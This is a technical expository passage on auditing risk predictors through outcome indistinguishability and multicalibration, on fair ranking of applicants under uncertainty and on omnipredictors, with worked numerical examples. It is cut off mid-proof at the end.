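The test only has to return 1 about equally often for real and simulated outcomes, and a result of 1 is neither good nor bad in itself. Forecasting researchers usually work instead with tests that a good forecaster should pass. Comparing real and simulated outcomes allows more kinds of test, such as one based on the gap between two groups' outcome rates. If the two groups really do equally well, they must also do about equally well in the simulated outcomes.

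The definition assumes an auditor who looks at one patient at a time, but Dwork and colleagues also cover auditors who look at many patients together. Under mild conditions, a tolerance of $\varepsilon/k$ for single patients guarantees a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ for batches of $k$. For example, a tolerance of 0.001 for one patient keeps the gap for batches of 100 within 0.1.

### Four levels of access

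Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board always sees patients' files and outcomes, and may see more. In the table, $s$ is the size of the largest test, $q$ is the number of queries a test makes, and $d$ is the number of yes/no features in a file.

| What the board sees besides files and outcomes | Name of the level | Size of a predictor that can pass |
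|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No access | about $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The program's score for each sampled patient | Sample access | about $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The score of any patient the board asks about | Oracle access | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| The program's code | Code access | up to $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

Without access to the scores, the board can check multiaccuracy by using a test for each group that returns 1 for members with outcome 1 and 0 for everyone else. The gap is the error in the group's average score multiplied by the group's share of the population. For the older men, this is $0.2\times0.25=0.05$. If every group makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, a tolerance of $\alpha\gamma$ for these tests keeps the error in every group's average score within $\alpha$.

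The argument also works in reverse. Any test defines two groups: the people for whom it returns 1 if their outcome is 1, and the people for whom it returns 1 if their outcome is 0. The test can return 1 at different rates on real and simulated outcomes only if the average score is wrong in at least one group. If both averages are within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth, the gap between the rates is at most $\varepsilon$.

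If the board sees the sampled scores, it can check multicalibration by looking at one score at a time. For example, the earlier predictor gave a random half of people a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, although everyone's true probability was 0.5. A test for "score of 0.9 and outcome 1" returns 1 with probability 0.25 on real outcomes and 0.45 on simulated ones.

In general, each combination of a group and a score gives the board a test. Conversely, each test defines two groups for every score, and calibration within those groups limits the test's gap. Converting between tests and groups loses some precision. If there are $m$ different scores and the smallest group makes up a fraction $\gamma$ of the population, a tolerance of $\alpha^2\gamma/m$ for the tests guarantees multicalibration within $\alpha$. In the other direction, multicalibration within $\varepsilon/4$ guarantees a tolerance of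 $\varepsilon$ for the tests. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.01 and there are ten scores, the tests need a tolerance of 0.00001. A board that wants to protect small groups this strictly needs a very large number of records.

### What it takes to pass

Dwork and colleagues construct predictors for all four levels with one algorithm, which is related to the correction algorithm for multicalibration. It starts by giving everyone a score of 1/2 and looks for a test with a gap larger than $\varepsilon$. If that test returns 1 more often on real outcomes, the algorithm adds half the gap to the scores of people for whom the test returns 1 only with outcome 1, and subtracts the same amount from the scores of those for whom it returns 1 only with outcome 0. If the test returns 1 less often on real outcomes, the algorithm swaps the addition and subtraction.

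Each update lowers the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by at least $3\varepsilon^2/4$. The distance starts at no more than 1/4, so with exact estimates there are at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ updates, or 33 when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

The size of the finished predictor depends on whether the board's tests can query the predictor. Each update adds a copy of a test to the predictor. If the tests make no queries, 33 updates add 33 copies. But a test that makes ten queries must contain ten copies of the current predictor, so the size grows at least tenfold with each update. After 33 updates, the predictor could be more than $10^{33}$ times the size of a test.

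For some populations, no construction can avoid this kind of growth if counting cliques in a network is as hard as computer scientists believe. A clique is a set of people who all know one another. All known methods for counting cliques of size $k$ among $n$ people take time that grows as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $k$.

Dwork and colleagues design a population in blocks, where each person's file describes a network of people. In one block, the outcome is a yes/no fact about the number of three-person cliques in the network. In the next block, it depends on the number of four-person cliques, and so on. Counting four-person cliques from scratch is harder than counting three-person ones. But an auditor who can look up three-person counts can find the number of three-person cliques among each network member's acquaintances, add up the results and divide by four.

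The predictor can supply those smaller counts. An auditor with query access can check the outcomes in each block by asking about people in the block before it, and the time this takes hardly grows from block to block. A predictor that passes every check must get even the hardest block right, and doing so takes far longer than any of the checks. Because a predictor may be wrong about some people, the auditor in the full proof asks several related questions to recover each correct answer.

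This hardness also applies to code access, because an auditor can run the code to answer queries. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version under a weaker assumption, but for a much smaller tolerance and a population that no known efficient program can simulate.

### The case for letting auditors query the algorithm

For the population with blocks of networks, some fairly small predictor passes all the tests of a given size that use only sampled scores, but no small predictor passes the tests that use queries. An auditor with a fixed amount of computing power can thus catch more with queries than without them. Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in American courts, should at least be able to query the algorithm, not only see its past predictions.

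Results from the same work limit this argument, however. If the medical board asks all its questions before it sees the sampled patient, and keeps a $t$-bit summary of the answers, the questions add nothing in principle. There are only $2^t$ possible summaries, so one can write a separate test for each, with the summary built in, and apply those tests to sampled scores. The questions help only when the board chooses them based on the sampled patient.

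The population in the proof is also artificial. Its outcomes are linked so that one person's outcome helps to check another's, and the theorem gives no reason to think the outcomes of defendants or patients are linked like this. A vendor asked for query access could reasonably reply that sampled scores are enough to check multicalibration, though that reply is weaker if the vendor chooses the sample. Auditors with query access can also alter one feature in a file to see whether the score changes, or test rare kinds of patients. These are good practical reasons for query access, but they don't depend on the theorem.

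### How far off a given predictor is

An auditor usually wants to know how large an error is, not just whether one exists. Simple arithmetic is enough for a short list of groups, but if the groups are too numerous to list, such as all groups defined by small decision trees, the auditor needs a learning routine to search for the group with the largest error.

Okoroafor proves that this search can be intractable for the ordinary multicalibration error, even when a computer can quickly find the worst group at any one score. The hard part is choosing a direction of error (too high or too low) for every score at once.

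The proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible cross between them. Each score corresponds to a point, and the direction of the score's error corresponds to the side that the point is on. Even finding a division close to the best is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On standard assumptions, therefore, no efficient algorithm can always estimate the ordinary error to within a certain constant factor.

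An auditor can measure the swap error by searching one score at a time. For the ordinary error with 100 scores, trying every combination of directions takes $2^{100}$ searches, but Okoroafor gives a shortcut that needs fewer than 400. Apart from sampling error, the shortcut's estimate is never too high, though it can be too low by a factor of 10, the square root of the number of scores.

Since the swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, a small swap error is enough to show that the ordinary error is small too. A large swap error is harder to interpret, because the ordinary error could be up to 100 times smaller. Estimating the swap error may also require more data. If the collection has a VC dimension of 100 and the auditor wants an estimate within 0.1, the guarantees require about a million outcomes for the swap error and 20,000 for the ordinary error, ignoring constants and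 logarithms. Nobody yet knows whether fewer outcomes would be enough.

Checking a predictor can thus be harder than learning one, since Okoroafor's training algorithm needs only a feasible number of searches. A builder can choose a predictor whose error is easy to control, but an auditor has to check whatever predictor the builder supplies. The hard cases are again artificial, and a regulator can avoid them by requiring scores rounded to, say, ten values, for which even the exhaustive method is feasible.

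### Separating error from noise

Even a perfect predictor can show measured error in a finite sample. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) uses simulated peer review and credit decisions, so the researchers know every probability exactly. They estimated the multicalibration error of the true probabilities over about 50 groups in each setting. The estimate was above zero at every sample size they tried, although the actual error is zero.

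To measure this noise, an auditor can simulate an outcome for each person from their score, calculate the error as if these outcomes were real, and repeat this many times. Errors in the real data count as evidence against the predictor only if they are clearly larger than the simulated ones.

An audit can fail to find an error without ruling one out. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) therefore provides separate procedures for certifying that a group's error is within a tolerance and for flagging a group whose error exceeds it. For example, the earlier group of 100 people had a gap of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.046, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from about −0.04 to 0.14. With a tolerance of 0.1, the auditor can neither certify the group nor flag it.

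Better predictors can be harder to check. *The Verification Tax* (2026) studies classifiers that attach a confidence to each answer and are rarely wrong. If the error rate is $r$, the smallest difference in calibration that a benchmark of $n$ items can detect between two models is

$$\left(\frac{L\,r}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the calibration gap can change as confidence changes. With $L=1$, an error rate of 1% and 10,000 items, this is 0.01, which is as large as the error rate itself.

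### Errors that samples cannot measure

Auditors cannot compute some measures of error because the data lack the necessary information. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposed one such measure, the average distance the scores would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. It needs no arbitrary bins, but it can depend on probabilities that nobody observes.

Suppose half of a population scores 0.4 and the other half 0.6, and 50% of each half have outcome 1. If everyone's true probability is 0.5, the only perfectly calibrated predictor gives everyone 0.5, so the distance is 0.1. Suppose instead that each person's outcome was certain from the start. A perfectly calibrated predictor can then give 0.6 instead of 0.4 to 5% of the population, all with outcome 1, and 0.4 instead of 0.6 to another 5%, all with outcome 0. Now 40% of the people at 0.4 have outcome 1, as do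 60% of those at 0.6. The scores of a tenth of the population changed by 0.2 each, so the distance is at most 0.02.

If every file is unique, the outcomes look the same in both cases. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) proves that the number of outcomes needed to estimate the calibration distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of different files. Calculating the distance exactly is NP-hard even for someone who knows the whole population, though Qiao gives a method for approximating it.

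A smaller sample, of about $1/\varepsilon^3$ outcomes, ensures that the distance calculated from it exceeds the true distance by at most $\varepsilon$. The calculated distance can still be too low, which is the more dangerous mistake in an audit. In the example, the calculation treats each sampled person's recorded outcome, 0 or 1, as certain, so it gives about 0.02 or less even when the true distance is 0.1.

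Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) take up the same problem for many groups at once in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*. They want a measure that reflects how much a predictor would have to change to be multicalibrated, and that auditors can estimate from samples. Two natural extensions of the distance each fail one of these requirements. One of the alternatives they propose requires calibration on intersections of groups, such as older men when the collection contains men and older patients. They also find that distances of this kind often have no false minima, so a builder who can't reduce the distance with small changes to the scores has usually reached the lowest value.

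Another solution is to limit the tests. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) treats calibration as indistinguishability between real and simulated outcomes, and describes restricting the tests as crucial for efficient auditing. One such restriction, smooth calibration, allows only tests whose weights change gradually with the score. In the example, the smooth calibration error is 0.01 in both cases. An auditor can estimate this error from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ outcomes, but can't use it to tell which of the two cases is real.

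### What a passed audit means for one person

A predictor can pass every feasible test and still be wrong about everyone. If half of all applicants are certain to repay and the rest are certain not to, but no feasible test can distinguish the two groups, a predictor that gives everyone a score of 1/2 will pass. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect.

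A stronger requirement, prediction indistinguishability, is that no test can tell the scores from the true probabilities. One simple test shows why this is too strong. The test receives an outcome and a probability, and returns 0 with a chance equal to the difference between them. For the secretly certain applicants, the true probabilities always match the outcomes, so the test always returns 1. With scores of 1/2, it returns 1 only half the time. When the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1, any predictor that passes this test must give scores close to the true probabilities. Nobody can run the test in practice either, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

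People still disagree about what an individual probability means. Dwork and colleagues cite a review by Philip Dawid, who surveys the main philosophical accounts, including frequencies, personal beliefs and physical tendencies, and concludes that individual risk is still elusive. Dwork and colleagues treat the scores as a model of how outcomes arise, which people can use as long as nobody can refute it from the data. This approach doesn't require choosing between the philosophical accounts.

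A predictor can pass tests even if it was built without knowledge of the process that produces the outcomes. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved that for any test of forecasts, some forecasting method that requires no such knowledge passes at least as often as the true probabilities would in the least favourable possible world. Outcome indistinguishability is more demanding in one respect, because it compares simulated outcomes with those of the actual world, not the least favourable one. Still, passing doesn't give a score of 0.7 a deeper meaning for a patient.

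Passing is also provisional, because the auditor may again be able to tell real outcomes from simulated ones if a hospital collects new information about its patients, such as genetic test results. The algorithm can then continue from the current scores, using the new information. Each successful challenge brings the scores closer to the truth by a minimum amount, so only a limited number of challenges can succeed for a fixed tolerance.

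### When two models disagree

Two predictors can pass the same audit and give the same person very different scores. Suppose a disease depends on smoking and blood pressure, and the four combinations in the table are equally common. One predictor uses only smoking and the other uses only blood pressure.

| Patients | Share with the disease | Smoking model | Blood pressure model | Both models after reconciliation |
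|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers, high blood pressure | 90% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Smokers, normal blood pressure | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Non-smokers, high blood pressure | 50% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Non-smokers, normal blood pressure | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both original models are perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole. But a smoker with normal blood pressure scores 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other, so whether they get treatment might depend on which model the hospital bought.

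One measure of such variation, proposed in the 2019 ranking paper, is how many members of a group reach the top tenth under different rankings that fit the evidence. This number can vary widely because the data are poor or because the requirements for fitting the evidence are weak. At the poorer school, for example, where all the files look alike, giving a random half of the students a score of 1 and the rest 0 satisfies multiaccuracy, but multicalibration rules it out because only half of the students who score 1 graduate on time.

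*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that two parties who accept the same data can use their disagreement to improve their models. The parties find the people for whom one model's score is higher than the other's by more than $\varepsilon$. The models' average scores for this group also differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so at least one is off from the group's average outcome by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. The parties correct that model by shifting its scores for the group so that their average matches the average outcome, and then look for disagreements again.

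If the models disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ about at least a share $\alpha$ of the population, then one model is the higher of the two for at least half of those people. Correcting the worse model for them lowers its mean squared error by at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

Each model's error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so with exact averages the process ends after at most $16/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ corrections. The example takes four. Half of the smokers with normal blood pressure have the disease, so the smoking model's score for them falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and the other model's rises from 0.3 to 0.5. For non-smokers with high blood pressure, the smoking model's score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the other model's falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

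Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein conclude that individual probabilities can't be known but can be challenged, and that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. The smoker with normal blood pressure benefits because both models now give the correct rate for such patients.

After reconciliation, the models give identical scores to everyone, but these scores are still off by 0.2 for half of the patients. For example, smokers with high blood pressure score 0.7, although 90% of them have the disease. The original models were calibrated at 0.7 and reconciliation broke this, so an auditor should check calibration again afterwards. To compute reliable averages for the corrections, the parties also need enough outcomes that they haven't already used to choose whom to correct.

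The procedure also assumes that the parties agree on which outcomes and which population matter. It can't settle a dispute between a hospital that predicts illness and an insurer that predicts costs. Even after the procedure, two models' predictions can still differ slightly for everyone and widely for a small share of people. If a hospital treats patients who score above 0.5, a patient who scores 0.49 on one model and 0.51 on the other would be treated under only one of them.

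## Ranking people by their likely outcome

A university with 1,000 places to fill might rank applicants by their estimated chance of graduating within four years and admit the top 1,000. Dwork and colleagues (2019) asked when such a ranking agrees with recorded outcomes. This question is harder to answer for rankings than for scores, because an applicant's rank also depends on everyone else's score.

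### How accurate scores can lead to a bad ranking

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 500 places. Each applicant in one group of 300 has a 1/3 chance of graduating. Of the other 700, half are certain to graduate and half are certain not to. The correct ranking puts the 350 applicants who are certain to graduate first, and the group of 300 gets the remaining 150 places. About 400 of the 500 students then graduate.

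Suppose the predictor gives the 300 their exact probability but gives everyone else a score of 1/2. The whole group falls to the bottom of the ranking and gets no places, and only about 250 students graduate. Checking the group's own scores would find no errors, because they are exact. If the features cannot separate the students who are certain to graduate from the rest, 1/2 is the best score anyone can defend. But if they can, the group has lost 150 places because of errors in other students' scores.

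Sorting also magnifies small errors. If every applicant's true probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, errors of 0.002 can reverse the entire order. Dwork and colleagues therefore check whether a ranking is consistent with some accurate set of scores, instead of comparing people's positions with those in the correct ranking. A ranking is consistent with a set of scores if nobody scores higher than a person ranked above them and people who share a rank share a score.

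A fair ranking needs guarantees for groups, because a predictor can be accurate on average and still rank the people most likely to graduate last. If 1% of applicants are certain to graduate and everyone else has a 1% chance, a predictor can score the certain graduates 0 and everyone else correctly. It then ranks the certain graduates last but is off by only 0.01 on average.

### Two ways to compare a ranking with the record

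Domination-compatibility compares two groups at a time. A group $S$ dominates a group $T$ if, wherever the university puts the cutoff, it admits at least as large a share of $S$ as of $T$. If the groups are the same size, one can then pair each member of $S$ with a different member of $T$ who ranks no higher. Domination-compatibility requires that no group in the collection dominate another whose record is clearly better.

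The definition also covers near-domination. Let $\gamma$ be the most by which $T$'s share above any cutoff exceeds $S$'s, or zero if it never does. With $\bar y$ for a group's average outcome and $\alpha$ for the tolerance, every pair must satisfy

$$\bar y_S+\gamma+\alpha\ \ge\ \bar y_T.$$

In the example above, the applicants who are certain not to graduate dominate the group of 300, even though their graduation rate is 0 and that group's is 1/3. The ranking fails if the collection contains both groups.

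Evidence-consistency is stricter because it requires a single set of scores that fits the whole ranking and matches the average outcome of every group in the collection to within $\alpha$.

Evidence-consistency implies domination-compatibility with twice the tolerance. Suppose the scores $p$ fit the ranking. The people who score above any value $v$ are then exactly those above some cutoff, so the share of $S$ scoring above $v$ is at least $T$'s share minus $\gamma$. A group's average score is

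$$\mathbb{E}[p]=\int_0^1\Pr[p>v]\,dv,$$

so $S$'s average score is at least $T$'s minus $\gamma$. Each average score is within $\alpha$ of the group's average outcome, which means $S$'s average outcome can be lower than $T$'s by at most $\gamma+2\alpha$.

The converse is false. Dwork and colleagues construct a population of 100 people with two groups of 50, A and B. A third group, C, contains ten people from each.

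| Place in the ranking | People | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 40 members of B | 1 |
| Middle | Group C: 10 members of B and 10 of A | 1 for those in B, 0 for those in A |
| Bottom | 40 members of A | 0.5 |

The average outcomes are 1 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for A. B dominates C and C dominates A, so the ranking agrees with the record for every pair. But no set of scores can match all three averages. If the 20 people in C share a rank, they must all score 0.5, and the average for B is then at most $(40\times1+10\times0.5)/50=0.9$.

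Domination-compatibility is equivalent to a much weaker condition, in which each pair of groups may have its own set of scores. Those scores must fit the ranking and reproduce the gap between the two groups' averages, but they need not match either average.

### A better group in the middle of the ranking

Even evidence-consistency allows rankings that are plainly unfair. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have a 0.8 chance of graduating and the other 800 have a 0.5 chance. A predictor gives the 200 their correct score of 0.8 and gives each of the others a score of 1 or 0 by coin toss.

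| Place in the ranking | Applicants | Score | Share who graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | about 400 of the 800 | 1 | 50% |
| Middle | the 200 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Bottom | about 400 of the 800 | 0 | 50% |

As in the earlier examples with random scores, the averages for large groups chosen beforehand are still about right, so the ranking is evidence-consistent. But with 400 places, the university admits almost none of its 200 strongest applicants. About 200 of its students graduate, compared with 260 if it had admitted those applicants first.

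People in the top tier do worse than people in the tier below it, so the problem is visible in the outcomes. But the top tier is not one of the groups in the collection, because nobody could have specified it before seeing the ranking.

This can also happen without coin tosses or bad intentions. Suppose a learner's only information is that two groups overlap and that their average rates are 0.8 and 0.5. A natural ranking puts people who belong only to the first group at the top, then people in both groups, then people who belong only to the second. But the people in both groups might have the highest rate. For example, if each group has 100 members and they share 50, the true rates could be 0.7 for people only in the first group, 0.9 for people in both, and 0.1 for people only in the second.

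### Adding the groups that the ranking creates

An obvious fix is to add the ranking's tiers to the collection. This forces the tiers into roughly the right order, but the ranking can still be wrong within a group. In another of Dwork and colleagues' examples, 80% of people belong to a majority and 20% to a minority. In each group, half are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail. The ranking puts the majority's successes and the minority's failures in the top tier, and everyone else in the bottom tier.

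The top tier has a success rate of 80% and the bottom tier 20%, so the tiers are in the right order overall. The majority and the minority each average 50%, as they should. But within the minority, the tiers are in reverse order.

The remedy is to treat the members of a group who fall in the same tier as an additional group, unless there are very few of them. The minority members in the top tier then form a group with a success rate of 0, and they dominate the minority members in the bottom tier, even though the latter have a success rate of 1. Dwork and colleagues call these stronger requirements reflexive because the groups now depend on the ranking being tested.

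With these groups added, domination-compatibility and evidence-consistency become equivalent, up to a factor of two in the tolerance. Proving the new direction requires building a single set of scores from the pairwise comparisons. Each tier's score is the lowest average outcome in that tier or any tier above it. If the tiers average 0.80, 0.78 and 0.79 from the top down, their scores are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.78. The scores fit the ranking because they never rise from a higher tier to a lower one.

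The scores also match the average outcomes of each group within each tier, to within $\alpha$. A group's members in a tier share a rank with the rest of the tier, so they dominate it, and their average outcome can't be more than $\alpha$ below the tier's. The tier's score is never higher than the tier's average, so the score exceeds the members' average by at most $\alpha$. The score is also the average outcome of some tier at or above theirs. That tier dominates them, so their average can't be more than $\alpha$ above the score.

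Matching outcomes for every group within every tier is almost the definition of multicalibration, except that multicalibration uses scores instead of tiers. Sorting people by multicalibrated scores therefore gives a reflexively evidence-consistent ranking. Conversely, any scores that show a ranking to be reflexively evidence-consistent can be made multicalibrated by an arbitrarily small adjustment. The adjustment is needed only because two tiers might have the same score. The single notion of fairness in *A complexity-theoretic perspective on fairness* rests on this equivalence.

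Fair ranking needs no new training method. A builder can train a multicalibrated predictor and sort people by its predictions, which avoids rankings like the one based on coin tosses.

### Who gets the last places

Other approaches judge a ranking by how it distributes places or attention. We can compare them using the two schools from the earlier example. At the wealthy school, 50 applicants score 0.9 and 50 score 0.1, while all 100 applicants from the poorer school score 0.5 because their files look alike. The university has 60 places.

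If the university sorts applicants by score, the 50 strong applicants from the wealthy school get in and the last ten places go to the poorer school. The ranking doesn't determine which ten students from the poorer school get in, so the university has to choose them by lottery or some other rule.

Quota methods set a share of places for each group and fill it with that group's best candidates. Texas and California have used a version of this, admitting the top-ranked students from each high school. Exposure criteria come from search engines and concern the attention each position receives, which matters most when readers stop partway down a list. In admissions, the first and last places are worth the same, so a group's exposure is its share of the places. Both schools have an average score of 0.5, so dividing exposure by merit gives the same result here as dividing places by group size.

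*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) addresses rankings whose scores are less informative for one group than for another. Its criterion, Equal-Opportunity Ranking, is modeled on a fair lottery among the candidates who would succeed. The expected share of these candidates who are selected should be the same in every group.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) instead defines fairness for individuals. If applicant A is at least as good as B with probability 0.6, then A should rank at least as high as B with probability at least 0.6. More generally, an applicant who belongs among the best $k$ with some probability should be in the top $k$ of the ranking with at least that probability. The university can achieve this by drawing each applicant's merit at random from its beliefs about them and sorting by the draws. In this example, each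 draw is 1 with the probability given by the applicant's score and 0 otherwise, and ties are broken at random.

| Rule for the 60 places | Wealthy school | Poorer school | Expected graduates | Chance of a place for students who would graduate (wealthy, poorer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by score | 50 | 10 | 50 | 90%, 10% |
| Equal quotas | 30 | 30 | 42 | 54%, 30% |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | about 21 | about 39 | about 39 | 39%, 39% |
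| Sort by random draws | about 30 | about 30 | about 40 | 49%, 30% |

Sorting by score produces the most graduates, but able students at the poorer school bear nearly all the burden of the missing information. Equal-Opportunity Ranking divides that burden evenly and produces about 11 fewer graduates. Like equal opportunity in the earlier example, the last two rules also give the university more reason to collect better data about the poorer school.

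To meet a quota, the university can keep one evidence-consistent ranking and take the top students from each school. But *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* warns that errors in recorded group membership can seriously undermine the guarantees of such methods.

Random draws depart further from the evidence-based approach. Among applicants who draw a 1, about 82% of those from the wealthy school would graduate, compared with 50% of those from the poorer one. The ranking puts both groups in the same tier, so it is not reflexively evidence-consistent. It is fair only with respect to people's chances before the draw.

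### Whether a lottery is acceptable

A university with one place left might choose an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90. Singh and colleagues call this essentially random tie-breaking, but with a rule the university can defend. They think a real lottery deserves consideration, though they concede that it is less satisfying for a single important decision, because only one of two equally good applicants gets the place even though both had the same chance. When the same candidates compete many times, the results even out. Frequent lotteries also make it easier to verify that the draws took place.

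Singh and colleagues' rule depends only on who is better, not on how much better. Under this rule, a funding agency choosing between a reliable project and one with a 1% chance of a spectacular result could pick the second at most 1% of the time. They reply that an agency that wants spectacular results should build that preference into its definition of merit.

The full version of *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) reports two tests. With film ratings, sorting by random draws lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under the most extreme settings. In the other test, 213 people attending a 2020 conference received paper recommendations sorted by score, and 248 received recommendations sorted by random draws. The draws roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure and lowered the Gini coefficient, a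 measure of inequality, from 0.330 to 0.300. Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations.

None of the differences in users' behaviour were statistically significant, but the samples were small. Users with the randomised lists read 2.7 abstracts on average, while the others read 3.7, so a real loss is possible. The size of the loss also depends on how informative the scores are. In the school example, the loss is about a fifth of the graduates.

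*Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions* (Devic, Korolova and colleagues, 2024) shows that randomising also keeps small prediction errors from causing large biases in a ranking. Suppose ten applicants come from two equally common types, and everyone's true probability is 0.5, but the predictor gives one type 0.501 and the other 0.499. Sorting by score gives the top place to the first type 99.9% of the time, and this bias remains however small the error becomes. With random draws, the first type gets the top place only about 50.1% of the time.

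Devic and colleagues prove that any ranking rule without randomness must sometimes change the ranking abruptly after a tiny change in the predictions, unless it ignores them. With random draws, a person's chance of any position changes by no more than the total change in the predicted probabilities. They also show that multiaccurate scores keep each group's chances close to the correct ones at every position, and that multicalibration extends this to group members with similar scores.

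That guarantee is weak for long lists. With a tolerance of 0.001, it ensures that a group's chance of filling a given position is right to within 20 percentage points for ten candidates, but it ensures nothing for 100. A university could compromise by using random draws some of the time and sorting by score otherwise. In the school example, using each method half the time would produce about 45 graduates.

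### Learning from ranks instead of outcomes

Amit, Reingold and Rothblum (2025), in *Accuracy vs. Accuracy*, identify a limit on every ranking learned from yes/no outcomes. Every member of group A might be a safer borrower than every member of group B, or half of B might be safer than all of A and the other half riskier. The recorded outcomes can look the same in both cases, so no method can determine from them how many members of each group belong near the top of the ranking.

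Training data that include each person's correct rank can settle this. Amit and colleagues can use such data to learn a ranking in which every group in the collection has roughly the right distribution of ranks, and therefore roughly the right share of its members above any cutoff. The correct ranks would usually have to come from experts, such as doctors or admissions officers, who may know things that are missing from the files but may also be biased.

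Even with such data, a university may have to choose between admitting the right number of people and making the fewest mistakes. Suppose 250 of 1,000 applicants deserve a place, but no efficient program can tell which ones. Every applicant then gets a calibrated score of 0.25, so a rule that admits only people with scores above 0.5 admits nobody and makes 250 mistakes. To admit the right number, the university would have to choose 250 people more or less at random. It would wrongly admit about 188 applicants and wrongly refuse about 188, making about 375 mistakes in total.

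Amit and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that this conflict is unavoidable for some populations. A program given the true ranks of all applicants could admit the right number without mistakes, but no efficient algorithm can learn those ranks from the training data.

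## Using one predictor for many decisions and populations

A ranking puts people in order, but someone still has to decide how far down the list to go. That decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which outcome data don't show. Evidence-based fairness therefore uses the predictor only to estimate how likely each outcome is. The decision-maker then weighs the possible mistakes and applies values to the scores. If this separation works, a hospital can train one predictor and use it for several decisions, and other hospitals may be able to use it too.

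### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs $c_0$ and a missed case costs $c_1$. Flagging a person whose probability of outcome 1 is $p$ costs $(1-p)c_0$ on average, and not flagging them costs $p\,c_1$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{c_0}{c_0+c_1}.$$

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag everyone whose predicted risk is above $1/(1+4)=0.2$. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

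For example, if 1,000 patients have calibrated scores, with 500 at 0.1, 300 at 0.3 and 200 at 0.7, then 280 have the disease.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 500 |
| False alarms | 60 | 270 |
| Missed cases | 140 | 50 |
| Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | 200 | 320 |
| Total cost if a missed case costs 4 | 620 | 470 |

Both columns use the same scores, and each threshold is better for the costs it was derived from. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives medical examples of decisions that could use the same prediction but have different costs. An estimate of infection risk might inform whether a person may go for a walk and whether they may work in a nursing home. A heart-disease score might inform a recommendation of daily aspirin or of cardiac catheterisation, and future treatments will have costs that nobody knows yet.

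A predictor trained for one weighting of errors may be useless for another. In an example from the same paper, a person has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their chance of outcome 1 is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. If missed cases and false alarms are equally bad, the best rule flags people for whom $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, so a simple linear model might use the score $x_1-x_2$. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule flags people whose chance is above 20%. Someone with features 0.2 and 0.6 has a 25% chance and should be flagged, while someone with 0.1 and 0.45 has an 18% chance and should not. But the linear model gives the second person the higher score (−0.35 against −0.4). Isotonic regression can't fix this, because it never reverses the order of two scores.

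### Omniprediction

Gopalan and colleagues call a predictor an omnipredictor if users can turn its scores into near-best decisions for every cost function in some family $\mathcal{L}$. "Near-best" means compared with a class $\mathcal{C}$ of rival rules, such as all small decision trees. Write $\ell(y,t)$ for the cost of action $t$ when the outcome is $y$. For each cost function in the family, there must be a way $k_\ell$ of turning scores into actions such that

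$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,k_\ell(f(x)))]\ \le\ \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,c(x))]+\delta.$$

The competing rule may be one trained specifically for those costs. The omnipredictor's user needs no further data and just treats the score as the true probability, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. For yes/no decisions, this gives the threshold above.

The true probabilities would satisfy this for any loss function and any rivals, but nobody can learn them in general. The main theorem of *Omnipredictors* is that multicalibration is enough for a broad family of loss functions. The loss must be convex in the action, which roughly means that an action midway between two others never has a loss greater than the average of theirs. It must also not change too abruptly as the action changes. If a unit change in the action changes the loss by at most $B$, a predictor with multicalibration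 error $\alpha$ has $\delta=2\alpha B$. The multicalibration error is the average covariance between a rival's action and the outcome among people with the same score.

The proof concerns the people with score $v$, a fraction $v$ of whom have outcome 1. A rival rule may treat these people differently from one another.

1. Replace the rival's actions with two averages, one over the people with outcome 1 and one over the people with outcome 0. Because the costs are convex, this can't make the rival do worse.
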